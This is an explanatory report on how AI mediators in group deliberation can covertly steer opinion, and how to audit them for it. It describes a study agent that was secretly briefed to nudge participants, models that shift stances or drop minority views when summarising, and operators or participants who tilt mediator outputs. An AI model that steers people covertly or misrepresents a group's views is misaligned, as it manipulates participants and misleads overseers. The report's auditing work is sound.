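# Covert opinion steering by AI mediators in group deliberation: how it arises, how to test for it, how to prevent it

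## What an AI mediator does and what would count as covert steering

An AI mediator, which some researchers call a facilitator, is a computer system that helps a group discuss a question without being a member of the group. It summarises or rephrases what people have said, asks them questions, or drafts a statement they might all endorse. The mediators discussed here run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to predict the next word and then trained further to write text on request.

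Interest in AI mediators comes from a long-standing difficulty in democracies, which is giving large numbers of people the chance to reason together. A citizens' assembly gives a small group, usually chosen by lot, time to do this, but it is expensive and excludes almost everyone. Referendums and online consultations are open to everyone but give participants little chance to reason. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that AI can bring something like small-group discussion to tens of thousands of people, but that public bodies lack the staff and audit capacity to keep control of it.

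Anyone who words a group's views has some power over those views, including a human chair who writes the minutes. But a chair sits in one meeting at a time, while a single language model can word the views of thousands of groups, with the same tendencies in each.

### The jobs a mediator does

Public bodies already use AI to summarise what residents say. Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to help analyse more than 4,000 long-form responses from residents on a contested land-use issue. Engaged California, a state programme, first used such tools for a discussion of rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. Weinberg, who describes both cases, also notes the known tendency of AI summaries to make people sound more aligned than they were and to lose uncommon views. Few officials will have time to check for these faults by reading 4,000 original responses.

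When an AI mediator restates, it rewords one contribution at a time. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The user could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. Conversation partners reported better conversations, and participants' policy positions did not change.

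Restating can also mean simplifying. The EU-funded iDem project, discussed in Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), rewrites official language for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. In one of Sharoff's examples, the system changed a life expectancy of 76.8 years for Scottish males to 77 years for boys born in Scotland. The difference is too small to mislead anyone, but readers have no reason to suspect that the number changed. Sharoff also proposes that language models turn personal stories into structured arguments for institutions to read, which would move the wording much further from the speaker's own.

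A mediator can also ask questions to draw out a vague opinion or find where a disagreement lies. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) include clarifying questions among a mediator's possible jobs, along with suggesting action plans that no participant has proposed. A mediator that suggests such plans is supplying content of its own, although they insist that people must remain free to reject it.

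Real deployments mix these jobs with others. Waves is a €1 million British project that New Local, one of its partners, described in *Co-designing Waves* (2025) as the country's largest trial of digital democracy. Its first trial, in the London borough of Camden, was about adult social care. Demos, the think tank leading the project, described that trial in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* (January 2026). More than 1,200 residents answered an opening question about what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. Then 41 of them, randomly selected to reflect the borough, met in three online sessions. A trained facilitator ran part of the conversation, and the residents ran the rest themselves while the software nudged anyone who had not spoken. Depending on the session, 83% to 93% agreed that they had opportunities to share their views in the self-run parts, though one participant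 noticed two people who hardly said a word. The ideas then went back to the wider public for comment before a last round with the smaller group.

Waves also uses "bridge-based ranking", which its co-director Carl Miller says in *Digital Democracy* brings up statements that create common ground across polarised audiences. Such a ranking affects which contributions people read, even if it doesn't change their wording.

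### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The standard example of a mediator that drafts group statements is the Habermas Machine, created by a team mostly at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, presented it in *Science* in October 2024. It is a "caucus mediator", meaning that it deals with each person privately and the participants never talk to one another directly. Groups usually had five members, and one question took about fifteen minutes.

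1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion ran to 65 words.
2. A generative model takes in all the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements (32, for instance), which differ in wording and in how they combine the views.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank those candidates, going by what that member wrote.
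4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and counts them. The counting rule, a form of ranked-choice voting, ensures that several near-identical candidates do not split the vote. The top statement wins this simulated election.
5. Participants receive several statements produced in this way, rate them and rank them. Their real rankings, counted under the same rule, pick the group's winner.
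6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system takes the critiques together with the original opinions and the winning statement, and repeats the drafting and the simulated election to produce revised statements.
7. Participants rate and rank the revised statements, and finally choose between the best initial one and the best revised one.

Both models started as copies of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The reward model was trained on earlier participants' rankings, and the generative model on statements that participants had rated highly. The whole system is therefore built to produce statements that participants will endorse. When the team removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election accounted for most of the approval the statements won.

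In 75 groups of six, one member acted as the human mediator, with training and a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were amateurs, so this result is only weak evidence of how the AI would compare with professionals. In the main cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start.

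People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a matching weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. This increase may be a good way to protect dissenters, but it came from the procedure, and no participant voted for it.

The researchers told participants that an algorithm had generated the group statements, so the mediator's presence was not hidden. But participants did not see the candidate statements that lost the simulated election, or the ballots that the reward model had produced on their behalf. They also did not read one another's opinions in the main procedure, so nobody in the group could check the group statement against the views behind it.

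Someone who commissions a mediator today may well get a general chatbot prompted to find common ground, which is simpler than the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues (2026) treat this difference as important. The Habermas Machine has an explicit counting rule that an outsider can examine and change, whereas a chatbot that drafts one statement directly has no predicted ballots to inspect, and its weighting of the participants stays implicit.

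In a related design, AI agents deliberate in place of people. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform, modelled partly on the Habermas Machine, where AI agents interview their users and then write opinions and rank statements for them. By late May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents. Such delegation raises a different problem from mediation, because users may not know about most of the discussions their agents join.

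### Why a mediator differs from an open persuader

When a chatbot argues for a policy, people can discount what it says. They are less likely to discount a mediator's words, which are presented as a better wording of their own opinion or as what the group thinks. Tessler said in 2024 that the Habermas Machine "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator", in a press article that the blog Equality by Lot reposted as *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"*. That is a fair description of the aim, but a statement optimised for endorsement might still change people's opinions precisely because they endorse it.

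Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, put the difference into a small piece of mathematics. Let *x* be a person's opinion on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Others do not see *x*. They see the mediator's version of it,

*f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν*

where *ν* is the position that the mediator leaves unchanged, its neutral point, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that survives. With *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 0.7, an exactly balanced opinion of 0.5 comes out at 0.52. No reader would notice that. But in the authors' model people keep adjusting to what their neighbours seem to think, and the mediator then has the same effect as an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone listens to and who never changes position. The model describes large social networks over many rounds, so its results do not carry over directly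 to five people and two rounds of statements. What does carry over is the way a small, constant pull can pass for other people's opinions.

### Influence, steering, covert steering, manipulation

Influence is any effect a mediator has on what people think or decide. A mediator with no influence would be useless, and some influence is welcome, such as when a clear summary helps someone understand an opponent's argument. Steering is a narrower kind of influence, in which the mediator causes a group's opinions or decisions to shift in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it. A transcript of one discussion cannot establish that the mediator caused a shift. That requires a comparison with a control group that discusses the same question without the mediator.

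Steering is covert when participants do not recognise it, when the organiser's usual measures do not show it, or both. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or misleading a person's judgement. Tessler and colleagues rule out manipulating participants into agreement, as nearly everyone would, but to apply the rule one needs a sense of the word that does not cover every effect a mediator has. (Statutes have definitions of their own.)

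Suppose five neighbours discuss closing their street to through traffic. Two want it closed, two do not, and the fifth has no view. One of the opponents mentions in passing that ambulances would lose their quickest route. The mediator accurately includes this remark in its summary, the fifth neighbour finds it decisive, and the proposal fails. The mediator has influenced this group's decision. It becomes steering if the mediator includes remarks about emergency access in its summaries for every street where the council runs the exercise, and groups with the mediator reject closure more often than groups without it. The steering is covert if the neighbours take the summary for a plain record and the council looks only at how closely each group agreed.

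It is still hard to call this manipulation, because the remark was true and relevant, one of the neighbours had made it, and the fifth neighbour weighed it. In a second version, the summary contains the sentence "most of the group opposes closure" when only two of the five do, and the fifth neighbour goes along with a majority that does not exist. The vote still keeps the street open, but the mediator has produced that result through a false belief, which is manipulation even if the model wrote the false sentence by mistake. An intermediate version is harder to classify, because every sentence in the summary is true but the mediator drops the best remarks on the other side.

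### Two ways for steering to go undetected

Participants may not notice that a mediator is steering them. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which writing with an AI assistant shifted the opinions people expressed without their awareness. Telling participants that an AI is present does not rule this out, because they can know that an AI wrote a statement without knowing which way it leans. Reassuring survey answers do not rule it out either. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint, but we would expect the same answers if the mediator had steered them without their noticing.

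The organiser's measures may also fail to detect steering. Many organisers track satisfaction or a consensus score, which measures how closely group members agree but not what they agree on. A mediator can therefore change the decision without changing the score. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, where groups divided real money among charities.

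These failures can occur separately. An organiser who has told the mediator to favour one option knows about the steering, but the participants do not. Participants might also notice a slant and complain to each other while all the organiser's metrics look normal.

Weinberg describes a hypothetical case where both go wrong. A state government collects 15,000 responses on healthcare policy in English, Spanish and Mandarin, and an AI system condenses them into a five-page report. The Spanish-language responses stress access to care for undocumented residents, but the report puts them under a general heading about access and affordability. It also presents a split over rural clinics and urban hospitals as broad agreement on expanding healthcare infrastructure. Neither the participants nor the organisers can tell, because they have no accessible way to check the report against so many responses.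 Under the definition above, the bad summary becomes steering only when the government acts on it and chooses differently from how it would have chosen with an accurate one, even if no participant has changed their mind.

### Three sources of steering

Much of the evidence concerns unintended bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models from five families to write social media posts based on human-written texts on 13 contested topics, and explicitly told them to preserve the voice and meaning of the original. The models shifted the positions anyway, for example towards gun control and against atheism. So an organiser who writes "stay neutral" into the prompt can't assume, without testing, that the model will be neutral. A cruder sign of the same tendency appeared in one HABERMOLT deliberation, where 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written without consulting their users opened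 with an identical phrase about technical safety governance, although almost all of the agents had a substantial profile of their user to draw on. Low and colleagues cautiously interpret this as the model's own leanings replacing the user's.

Steering can also come from an operator's instruction. On the social media platform X, a feature called "Explain this post" uses the language model Grok to supply context for what a user has written. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran Grok on abortion posts, following X's published implementation. The generated context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to one specific guideline that X had given the model. The audit cannot establish whether X intended the bias, since an instruction written for a harmless purpose may well have a slant as a side effect. But it would not be difficult for an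 operator to steer a model deliberately. When the same team put statements of ideological viewpoint at the start of the instructions for the editing task, the biases moved in the predictable direction, and the lean in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative.

An operator can also steer a mediator in ways that are less noticeable than changing the prompt. In the Habermas Machine, the rule for counting the predicted ballots determines how much weight dissenters get, and Tessler and colleagues note that a designer could adjust it to amplify the minority on purpose. It also matters who the operator is, because a council that hires a vendor, which rents a model from a large laboratory, may never see the instructions that shape the council's consultation. Weinberg reports that public bodies routinely waive their rights to audit such systems or exercise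 them poorly.

Finally, a participant can game the system. The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they think. If someone overstates or invents a position, the reward model predicts that person's rankings from the false opinion, and the group statement changes accordingly. This still counts as steering by the mediator, because the distortion reaches the group in the mediator's words, which appear impartial. Counting ranks instead of strength of feeling offers some protection, because a participant who claims to hate an option can still only rank it last, but it does not protect against a well-chosen lie about the order. Tessler and colleagues suspect that some people would learn to tilt the result after using the system several times, even without understanding how it works. They call for adversarial testing to find out how likely this is and whether insincere input can be detected.

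## Finding the points where a mediator can change what a group hears

Steering must reach the group through the mediator's actions, whoever causes it. The mediator restates what one person said, repeats some proposals and not others, summarises the group's views, asks the next question, writes candidate statements and selects among them. An auditor can check each step separately if the organiser has kept the participants' original words, every message from the mediator, and the drafts and predicted ballots that participants never saw. Without the discarded drafts, nobody can properly check how the candidate statements were written and selected.

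Much of the relevant psychology predates language models and comes from experiments on individuals. We can use it to explain why a step might matter, but not to estimate how much in a real discussion.

### Restating one person's view

Suppose a neighbour in the street-closure discussion writes, "I could probably live with closing it, if the buses still get through." The mediator restates this as "You support closing the street, with provision for buses." This keeps her condition but turns reluctant acceptance into support. Another restatement might keep her reluctance but omit the condition, or mention the buses first and make her sound mainly concerned with public transport. She might accept any of these as close enough.

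The other neighbours are exposed to framing, where people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are described. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) by asking people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they said one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. When they said 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% did.

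The neighbour herself is susceptible to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever value is at hand and adjust too little. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 when it had stopped at 65. People know their own opinions better than they know UN membership, so a mediator's restatement of their opinion probably influences them less. But they have little reason to object if the restatement only slightly changes how strongly the opinion is expressed.

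Comparing each statement in a transcript with the mediator's restatement can reveal changes in meaning. The signs are lost conditions ("if", "unless"), stronger verbs, missing reasons, and restatements that the speaker approved without editing. One pair is weak evidence of bias, because every paraphrase differs from its original. Bias shows up only across many pairs, which is how Tsirtsis and colleagues found it in rewritten posts.

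### When the mediator talks to people one at a time

When a mediator restates something in private, no other listener is there to object. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan study presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, compared three ways of placing a voice agent in a discussion. Eighteen pairs of people who already knew each other played consultants to a fictional school and held three video discussions, about pizzas for a school celebration, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars. The agent, Lisa, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave it a preference on every topic and designed it to nudge people subtly towards it. Participants had assigned preferences too, but they did not know that Lisa had any.

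In one arrangement, Lisa sat at the virtual table and could speak at any time. In another, it stayed at the edge of the screen until someone invited it in. In the third, it was not in the shared call, but each person could talk to it alone in a side room.

At the table, people disagreed with Lisa openly, and sceptics often encouraged each other. But they also politely invited it to speak during lulls and asked it to check conclusions they had already agreed on, which gave it more chances to push its preference. In the side rooms, people rarely disagreed with it. They came with a specific question and tended to accept an answer that was relevant and seemed to agree with them. One participant asked about cooking as a way of creating kinship. Lisa called it a great idea and then suggested that students trace each spice to its place of origin, which suited its assigned preference for teaching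 students to see humanity as one interconnected group. Another pair had agreed on cultural experiences, but came back from their side rooms talking about trade, which shaped the rest of the conversation. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the persuasion went unnoticed because it looked like validation.

That conclusion rests on observation and interviews, and the researchers did not test whether people could detect the influence. Participants' ratings of how much Lisa had influenced the final decision did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. The researchers also varied Lisa's placement and the users' control over it together, so the study cannot separate their effects. No pair worked without Lisa, so the study did not measure how far it moved their decisions. Lisa was also an advocate with a hidden brief, unlike an honest mediator. But a mediator that restates people's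 views one at a time also begins by agreeing with them, and it can add something in the same way.

The sign of this influence is an idea that is absent from the person's message, first appears in the agent's private reply, and then appears in the main discussion as that person's proposal. Someone with only the main-room transcript would see only that two people had become interested in trade.

### Repeating some proposals and not others

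In a live discussion, the mediator also decides which proposals to bring up again. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have come across it before. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked participants to judge plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Participants gave higher ratings to the repeated statements.

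A related finding may matter more for group decisions. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (2007) that hearing one person repeat an opinion makes people think more of the group shares it. If a mediator mentions speed humps four times, members may come away believing that humps have wide support, even if only one neighbour suggested them, and only once.

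An auditor can count how often participants raised each proposal and how often the mediator did. A large difference is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove bias. A mediator may repeat a neglected idea so that a quiet member is heard, and the facilitator in Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment restated outlying proposals.

### Summarising the group

A mediator's summary of the group has an authority that no single member has, because it seems to come from someone with no stake in the outcome. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people identical articles under the names of trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. Opinions moved further when the source seemed trustworthy, although the difference had disappeared four weeks later. An AI mediator may start with more of this credibility than a person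 does. Tessler and colleagues report that participants found the Habermas Machine's statements more impartial than those written by human mediators. Readers are therefore not inclined to suspect that a summary has left something out.

There is now decent evidence that AI summaries represent minority opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 language models as summarisers of public opinion. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. A scoring model trained on human ratings then estimated, from 0 to 1, how well each summary captured each opinion. All the models captured the self-described minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also identified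 unusual opinions automatically, by their distance in meaning from the rest, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When they split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's smaller size does not explain the result.

These gaps are small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (correlation about 0.48). An average gap of 0.03 could mean that every unusual opinion was represented slightly less well, or that a few were left out entirely, which would be much worse for the people who held them.

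The groups identified by the two definitions of a minority overlapped by less than 10%. People who described themselves as a minority often wrote hesitantly, which the researchers think made their opinions easier to overlook. If so, a summary can favour confident writers over hesitant ones even when it treats both sides of the issue alike.

Comparing a summary with the whole discussion is a poor way to catch such losses. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, give a toy example in which John wants the office to buy more doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo wants pastries. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, a summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions scored 0.72 and one that left Ringo out scored 0.71, while a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.62. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level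 Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research in which summaries suppressed minority viewpoints while staying close in meaning to their sources.

Cunningham and colleagues instead check the summary speaker by speaker. They give a separate model only the summary, have it reconstruct what each speaker contributed, and compare each reconstruction with the actual speech. On this measure, the swapped summary scored 0.50 and the one without Ringo 0.51, compared with 0.56 for the paraphrase.

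They then applied the check to summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst, and two of the five models left many of them out entirely. Speaking order affected GPT-5's summaries least. English speakers and left-of-centre parties were also represented better. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, by contrast, the order of the opinions made no meaningful difference, which may be because they were short written answers rather than parliamentary speeches.

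Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias from speaking order. The bias shrank when the model summarised each speech separately, then gathered the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and then wrote the full summary, but the gaps between parties and languages persisted. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) also got fairer summaries by changing the task, which they framed in terms of how often opinions occur. The gain was clearest in larger models.

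Even an accurate summary may move a group further in the direction it already leans. According to social comparison theory, an older account of group behaviour, people adjust towards what they take to be the group's norm, and a summary of common ground shows them that norm. According to persuasive arguments theory, also an older account, a leaning group produces more arguments for its own side, and hearing these moves members further. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared an AI that summarised and sought common ground with one that introduced missing perspectives, in discussions of Dutch climate policy. More participants moved further in their group's initial direction with the summarising AI. But the experiment had only 16 students in four groups, and no comparison group without an AI. Groups often become more extreme without any help, so the summaries may have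 added nothing to that tendency.

Checking a summary against its transcript is tedious but simple. An auditor lists every participant and every distinct reason, and marks which of them appear in the summary. The auditor then looks for anything the missing ones have in common, such as being on the same side of the issue, using the same language, being expressed hesitantly, or coming in the middle of the discussion.

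### Choosing the next question

A question influences which reasons people look for. "What worries you about emergency access?" and "What would make it safer to cross here?" are both fair questions about the closed street, but the first will mostly produce reasons to keep it open and the second reasons to close it. Neither question contains a claim that anyone could dispute. This is framing again, together with the imbalance of arguments that persuasive arguments theory describes.

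Human organisers have the same power. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) complain in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that citizens' assemblies tend to inherit questions that someone else has framed and have struggled to redefine them. An AI mediator adds the ability to choose follow-up questions for each person separately, so no two members need answer the same one.

It is less clear how much this changes decisions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found that a language-model facilitator drew out more information, and a broader range of it, without lengthening discussions. Yet the groups were no more likely to choose the best option by the study's benchmark. So new information can enter a discussion without being used. This is only slightly reassuring about the power of questions, because the benchmark measured whether groups chose well, and a group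 can change its decision without choosing any better.

An auditor can sort the mediator's questions by the option they invite reasons for and by who received them, and then count the arguments that followed each question. If nearly all the questions about the closure's drawbacks went to its supporters, and nobody asked its opponents about its benefits, the discussion was lopsided even if each question was polite and relevant.

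### Writing the candidate statements

Participants can only choose among statements that someone has written. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism to make its candidate statements diverse or representative; it only prevented exact duplicates. They suggest that the set of candidates should ideally reflect the group's balance of opinion, while individual candidates try out different compromises.

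The voting rule does not solve this. The Habermas Machine counts votes with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of candidates. Revel and Pénigaud explain that the designers chose it for its "independence of clones", which keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Nicolaus Tideman defined this property in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987). Clones are candidates so alike that every voter ranks them next to one another.

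Suppose the model writes 30 versions of "add speed humps" and two of "close the street at school hours". The Schulze method is clone-independent, so speed humps neither gain nor lose from having more versions on the ballot. But if the model never writes a statement in favour of permanent closure, that option can't win, however many neighbours would have ranked it first.

The first drafts also affect the revisions, which start from the winning statement. Anchoring can occur again here, because asking for a change to a text is easier than asking for a different text.

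A mediator can also avoid drafting altogether. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) studies algorithms that select a few of the participants' own opinions, partly because summaries by language models introduce their own biases. This approach leaves participants' words unchanged, but the algorithm still determines which opinions the group hears. Even a rule that makes each selected opinion represent roughly the same number of people can return several that repeat one another, which wastes places in a short list.

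Evaluators can check this step by requesting all the candidate statements from every round, including those that lost the simulated election. They can then sort the statements by position and compare them with the original opinions. The clearest sign of a problem is a position that several people held but no candidate expressed.

### Selecting among the candidates

The Habermas Machine selects statements by predicting how participants would rank them, and these predictions can be wrong. Tessler and colleagues compare an inaccurate prediction to a confusing ballot, which some voters fail to fill in as they intended. Errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or in other languages, because language models can be worse at predicting their preferences. Random errors might cancel out over many discussions, but errors that mostly affect one part of the public would give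 its members less say each time. However, the original Habermas Machine study found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs.

The rule for counting approvals can also change which statement is selected. Revel and Pénigaud give the example of one statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve, and another that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve. A rule that favours cross-party support selects the second statement, because its support in the less favourable party is higher. If the parties are equal in size, a simple count of approvals selects the first, by 45% to 32.5%. Both rules are defensible, and whoever chooses the rule partly determines the outcome.

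### An illustration: three drafts with almost equal approval

In an invented example, ten neighbours rate three draft statements from 1 to 7. The drafts that would close the street permanently and close it only during school hours both average 5.2. The draft that would keep it open and add speed humps averages 5.1.

The three drafts score 52, 52 and 51 points in total. If one neighbour had given the third draft a 6 instead of a 5, all three would have tied. Publishing the third draft instead of the first changes the group's official position from closing the street to keeping it open, and lowers average approval by a tenth of a point. An organiser who tracks only endorsement would record a success whichever draft the mediator selected.

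For a single street, this is arguably harmless, since the group would have accepted any of the three drafts and somebody has to choose. But if the mediator settles close calls in the same direction for 500 streets, the city ends up with a traffic policy that no group insisted on. This could happen without anyone intending it. For example, the software might break ties by taking the first draft in the list, and the model might tend to write the mildest draft first.

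Approval ratings may often fail to distinguish between drafts. Revel and Pénigaud point to tests of Generative Social Choice, a system that writes a set of statements to represent different parts of a group. Participants liked statements that a language model had written directly about as much as those from the system's more elaborate procedure. To detect steering in the choice between drafts with similar scores, an auditor needs every draft's score, the position each draft takes and the rule for breaking ties. A run of near-ties that mostly favour the same position would be a sign of steering.

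### A second illustration: the order of votes picks the winner

Three neighbours, also invented, rank the options like this:

| Neighbour | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close the street | Speed humps | No change |
| Ben | Speed humps | No change | Close the street |
| Cara | No change | Close the street | Speed humps |

Ana and Cara prefer closure to humps, Ana and Ben prefer humps to no change, and Ben and Cara prefer no change to closure. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, called a cyclic majority, in 1785.

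Now suppose the mediator proposes to settle the matter in two votes, with the winner of the first going up against the remaining option. If the group starts with closure against humps, closure wins and then loses to no change. If it starts with humps against no change, humps win and then lose to closure. If it starts with closure against no change, no change wins and then loses to humps. If everyone votes honestly, the option that enters last always wins, even though both votes would look fair to the neighbours.

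Social choice theorists, who study how individual preferences combine into group decisions, call this agenda control. Richard McKelvey showed in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976) that when options differ in several respects, someone who knows the voters' preferences and sets the order of votes can usually lead a majority to almost any outcome. Michael Levine and Charles Plott reported in *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977) that they had designed the agenda for a flying club that was choosing new aircraft, and that the club chose the fleet the two of them wanted.

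The Schulze method considers all the pairs together, so the mediator has no voting order to control. In this example, though, it produces a three-way tie, and the tie-breaking rule decides the winner. The mediator can also control the result by leaving an option off the ballot, which works as well as ordering the votes. The no-change option wins if humps are left off, closure wins if no change is left off, and humps win if closure is left off.

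Cycles are probably uncommon in practice. If each of three voters is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in 18, produce a cycle. Discussion may make cycles rarer still. They cannot arise when everyone sees the options along one shared dimension, and Christian List and colleagues found in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013) that deliberation tends to bring people closer to this. An auditor with limited time should therefore look at near-ties first. To check for agenda control as well, the auditor need only collect everyone's full ranking before the first vote and work out whether a different voting order would have produced a different winner.

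## Testing restatements before the system meets a group

An organiser can test a mediator for bias before any participant arrives by giving it texts written by people on both sides of a question and checking whether its restatements shift toward one side. Revealing a bias takes hundreds of restatements, but collecting them doesn't require a live group, so the test is easy enough to repeat whenever the supplier changes the model or its instructions.

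### The audit, step by step

1. Collect texts that people have written on the questions the group will discuss, with equal numbers on each side. Old consultation responses are a good source because they resemble what participants will write. The set should include hesitant and conditional opinions.
2. Have the mediator restate each text several times, with the same model and instructions as in the real discussion, including the instruction to preserve meaning. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one attempt per text is not enough.
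3. Score every original and every restatement on one scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), without telling the scorers which version they are reading.
4. Subtract the original's score, *x*, from the restatement's score, *y*. The difference is *b = y − x*, and a positive *b* means that the restatement sounds more favourable than the original.
5. Average *b* for each topic. This average is the directional bias.

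If a question has more than two possible answers, such as closing a street, adding speed humps or changing nothing, each answer needs its own scale.

Take the neighbour who could "probably live with" closing her street if the buses still get through. Suppose her own words score 0.60 and the mediator's version, "You support closing the street, with provision for buses", scores 0.75. Her *b* is +0.15. Another neighbour would rather keep the street open but understands why parents worry, which scores 0.30. The mediator turns this into "You want the street kept open", which scores 0.25, so his *b* is −0.05. The average of the two is +0.05, a slight lean towards closure. (All these scores are invented.)

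Two texts are too few to support a conclusion. If *b* has a standard deviation of 0.15 across texts, 100 texts per topic give an average accurate to within about 0.03, and halving that error takes 400 texts. The 0.15 is a guess, which a pilot can replace with a measured value. Extra restatements of the same text help much less than extra texts.

The first step uses equal numbers of supporters and opponents because a mediator may make everyone sound more emphatic. Supporters then seem more in favour and opponents more opposed, and in a balanced set the two shifts tend to cancel out. In a set with 80% supporters, the same exaggeration would look like a bias towards closure.

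### What an average can hide

If the second neighbour's restatement had scored 0.15, the average would have been exactly zero, although both neighbours would have lost their hesitation.

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, found this pattern on a large scale. They gave nine language models 112 debate propositions and a position on each, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Each model wrote an argument for the position, and a fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and tried to identify the position. No model recovered the original position more than 70% of the time with its default set-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recovered the two strong positions at least 98% of the time, but "agree" only 15% of the time and "disagree" 14%, mainly because moderate positions came back as strong ones. Averaging the positions across both sides would have shown little of this shift.

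The models also turned neutral positions into support or opposition, and sometimes reversed a position. These failure rates are probably higher than a mediator's would be, since the models had to invent an argument from a bare label and then interpret it, whereas a mediator starts from a person's own words. But the three patterns are still worth checking for. Besides the overall average, an audit report should give *b* separately for supporters, opponents and undecided writers, and the share of restatements that ended up on the wrong side.

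The test should also count refusals. If a model declines to restate a contribution, there is no restatement *y* and therefore no *b*. If the model refuses one side more often, that side is heard less. *b* also misses people whom a summary leaves out, such as the mid-debate speakers that Cunningham and colleagues studied.

Expecting zero change in meaning is also slightly unfair, because people change meanings too when they reword things. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses a better comparison. It takes 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and then revised using expert feedback. Three language models revised the same essays using the same feedback. On a numerical measure of meaning, the students' revisions moved a little, in various directions. The models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction, even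 when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

In one of these grammar edits, the student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. The model reversed the comparison to "drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". An organiser can copy this design by asking a human facilitator to restate the same texts and comparing the two values of *b*.

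### Nine models and 13 topics

The most thorough published audit of this kind is by Tsirtsis and colleagues. They took texts from two collections that other researchers had already labelled by stance, one of single sentences from the web and one of Twitter posts. The texts covered 13 topics, including abortion, nuclear energy, school uniforms and Donald Trump. They asked the models to turn the sentences into posts and to improve the existing posts. The second task was based on a tool that LinkedIn offered for more than two years. Each model received three versions of the request and produced five answers to each.

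The team built five classifiers per topic to score the texts. Each classifier converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the list with the averages for texts labelled "in favour" and "against". It outputs a confidence score, from 0 to 1, that the text is in favour. The final score was an average of the five, with more weight for the more accurate classifiers. Combined, they classified 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the web sentences correctly, but only 82% of the posts on feminism.

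To estimate the bias, they used a mixed-effects model, a type of regression suited to repeated measurements:

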